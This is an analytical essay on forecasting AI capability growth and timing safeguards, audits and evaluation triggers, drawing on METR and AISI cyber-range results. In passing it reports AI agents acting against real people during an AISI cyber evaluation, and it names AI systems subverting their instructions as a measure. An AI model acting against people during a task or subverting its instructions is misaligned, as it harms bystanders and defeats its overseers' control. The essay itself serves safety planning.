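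If there is time for more tests, waiting can be better than acting now, even when the probability of harm is above the threshold. Suppose protection costs $5 million now or $10 million in a rush after the next tests, and would prevent a loss of $100 million. The chance of harm is 8%, so the rule favours acting now. But if there is a 20% chance that the tests will raise the probability to 40%, and they will otherwise lower it to zero, waiting costs $2 million on average, compared with $5 million for acting now. If the rush job cost $30 million, waiting would cost $6 million on average, and acting now would be better (own calculation).

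Published plans give some idea of how long different decisions take. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Experts took five months to build a hard new test of hacking ability, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

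The table shows how much METR's task-length horizon would grow over each of these periods, by our own calculation. The times for safeguards and security upgrades are assumptions.

| Decision | Time needed | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model before it helps build the next | 2–3 months | 1.5–1.8 times | 1.2–1.3 times |
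| Building a harder benchmark | 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Preparing safeguards for the next model | 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Carrying out a major security upgrade | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Starting audits after a law is signed | 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

The choice of slope hardly matters for scheduling evaluations. Amodei's waiting period would further reduce the need for a forecast, because evaluators would have time to study a model that already exists.

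Planning safeguards for the next model requires a forecast about one release ahead, and developers can improve safeguards considerably in that time. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests may not represent what determined attackers would try.

Organisations may get a few months to prepare their defences between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with the same hacking ability. The most capable models are usually closed, meaning the developer controls access to them, while anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months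 through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

If a security upgrade takes a year, an organisation that wants to finish before the open version arrives has to start five to eight months before the closed model comes out (own calculation). It therefore still needs a forecast, but one that looks five to eight months ahead rather than a full year. The gap between closed and open models could also change. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed ones.

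Legislation is the hardest case. Over 18 months, which excludes the time needed to draft and pass a bill, the forecasts from the two slopes differ by a factor of more than five. Lawmakers can avoid relying on such a forecast by writing duties that apply to whatever models exist at the time, such as an annual audit. At the recent pace, though, task length would grow tenfold between audits. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

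### Eight months of cyber tests

AISI's tests of hacking ability show how little warning a trend can give. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, landed well above both trends. A trend that doesn't depend on any one past model can still fail to predict the next one.

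The same two models also reached the limit of the test. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model AISI tested. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed AISI's other range, so measured ability rose considerably without a new model.

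AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's solutions had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

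Between February and December, task length would have grown 4.4-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, or 2.4-fold if it doubled every eight months (own calculation). But nobody had measured how task length relates to the chance of breaking into a hardened network, so a planner in February could not have used either figure to predict when this would happen. AISI warned in May that its trend didn't show when AI would reach any particular threshold, or how well models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

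The hardest tests gave no early signal either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate set of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the top "Elite" challenges, so somebody watching only that level would have missed the sharp rise at the lower levels. Measures of partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, therefore make better early warnings than a pass or fail on the hardest test.

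Zero Energy's result doesn't show how likely it is that a model could break into a particular well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection software but nobody responding to the attack. Zorz adds that a mistake in the router's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

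Many defenders don't need to know that chance precisely. After the test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC also said cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, although none of the advice was new. Such measures are cheap compared with a serious breach, so their cost-loss threshold is low. AISI had already urged organisations in May to invest in basic security, and the evidence then was enough to justify it. A costly redesign of a whole network has a higher threshold, so an organisation would want better evidence about defended systems first.

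### What frameworks and the EU Code ask for

Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories are expected to divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code doesn't set a minimum accuracy for these estimates.

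It also asks for a safety margin when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements to a model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The last item gives developers a reason to record and score their forecasts.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds that don't require predicting when a model will reach them. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While preparing Astra for release, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened its safeguards. Acting when a danger can't be ruled out means acting at a low probability, which the cost-loss rule justifies when the possible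 loss is large.

The threshold gave OpenAI very little warning, however. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it reached its conclusion "last night". Astra wasn't yet public, so OpenAI still had time to improve the safeguards for outside users. But it had no lead time for internal risks, such as theft of the model, because the model already existed.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also takes good judgement about the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Outside reviewers can find such problems, but only after the developer has made its assessment.

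### Safety margins and repeated tests

A developer who tests often doesn't need to know when a model will become dangerous years from now. The developer only has to set the trigger low enough that there is still time to respond once a model passes it. Suppose the tests are *I* months apart, the response takes *R* months, and capability doubles every *d* months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, and nobody finds out until the next one. The dangerous level must therefore be at least this many times higher than the trigger:

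$$M = 2^{(I+R)/d}$$

With tests every three months and a six-month response, the margin is a factor of 5.7 if capability doubles every 3.6 months. It falls to 2.4 if capability doubles every seven months and rises to 23 if it doubles every two. If the 3.6-month rate continues, a developer who wants to be ready for month-long tasks would need to set the trigger at about 30 hours, a level the best models had passed by November 2026. Monthly tests would reduce the margin to a factor of 3.8 and raise the trigger to about 43 hours (own calculation).

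A developer who uses margins still needs a forecast to choose *d*. But the forecast has to hold for only nine months instead of several years, and the developer can update it after every test. A developer who worries that the trend might break can assume a faster rate than the current one and accept more false alarms.

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, worked in a similar way. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the warning level about a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. If a model passed the warning level just after a test, the next test would come after a fourfold increase, when a further 1.5-fold increase would reach the dangerous level. That further increase would take three months if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and less than two months if better methods raised the growth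 to 15-fold a year (own calculation).

Tests that understate what models can do also reduce the margin. For its trend in hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy took 73 million tokens, about 29 times that limit (own calculation). A trigger based on the limited tests would have to allow for attackers who use more tokens.

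The tests also have to happen on schedule. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. A two-month delay requires a margin about 1.5 times as large at the 3.6-month doubling rate (own calculation). Evaluators are most likely to pause tests when models behave dangerously, which is when test results matter most.

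### Trends, scenarios and triggers

Some planners would extend the current trend and prepare for the date it gives, which lets them budget, hire and order equipment. So far, many forecasters who expected a slowdown have made worse predictions than the trends did. Sarma and colleagues agree that trends in compute and investment are informative about the near future. The main objection is that a plan built around one date fails if the slope changes, and the seven-month trend was 2.7 doublings too low after 20 months. Planners could assume a faster slope to be safe, but they would need a way to decide how much faster.

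Sarma and colleagues prefer to treat forecasts as scenarios. They want governments to prepare for very fast AI progress the way defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that planning for a hard case often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. But planners can't tell from a list of scenarios how much to spend on each, and those who refuse to give probabilities still imply them through their budgets. Spending $5 million to prevent a $100 million loss makes sense only if the chance of that loss is at least 5%, and it is better to discuss that number openly.

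Others would avoid dates and act when a measurement passes a set level. The measurement could be a test score or an indicator of how much AI research is automated. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes on capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. It recommends using several together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

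The biggest risk with triggers is that they leave too little time to respond. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions may not speed up along with AI research. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra, so a trigger based on that test alone would have given no warning. A safety margin helps only if an easier test shows progress earlier and somebody has already prepared the response.

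How much warning a response needs is a good guide to which approach to use. Triggers suit evaluations and safeguards, because these take a few months and developers can test models repeatedly. A response that takes a year or more to prepare can't wait for a trigger. A single trend is a poor guide that far ahead, so scenarios are more useful for choosing what to prepare. A legislature could combine the two approaches by passing a law now whose strictest duties apply only once models reach a stated level of capability. The slow work of drafting, debating and setting up an inspectorate would then come before the trigger.
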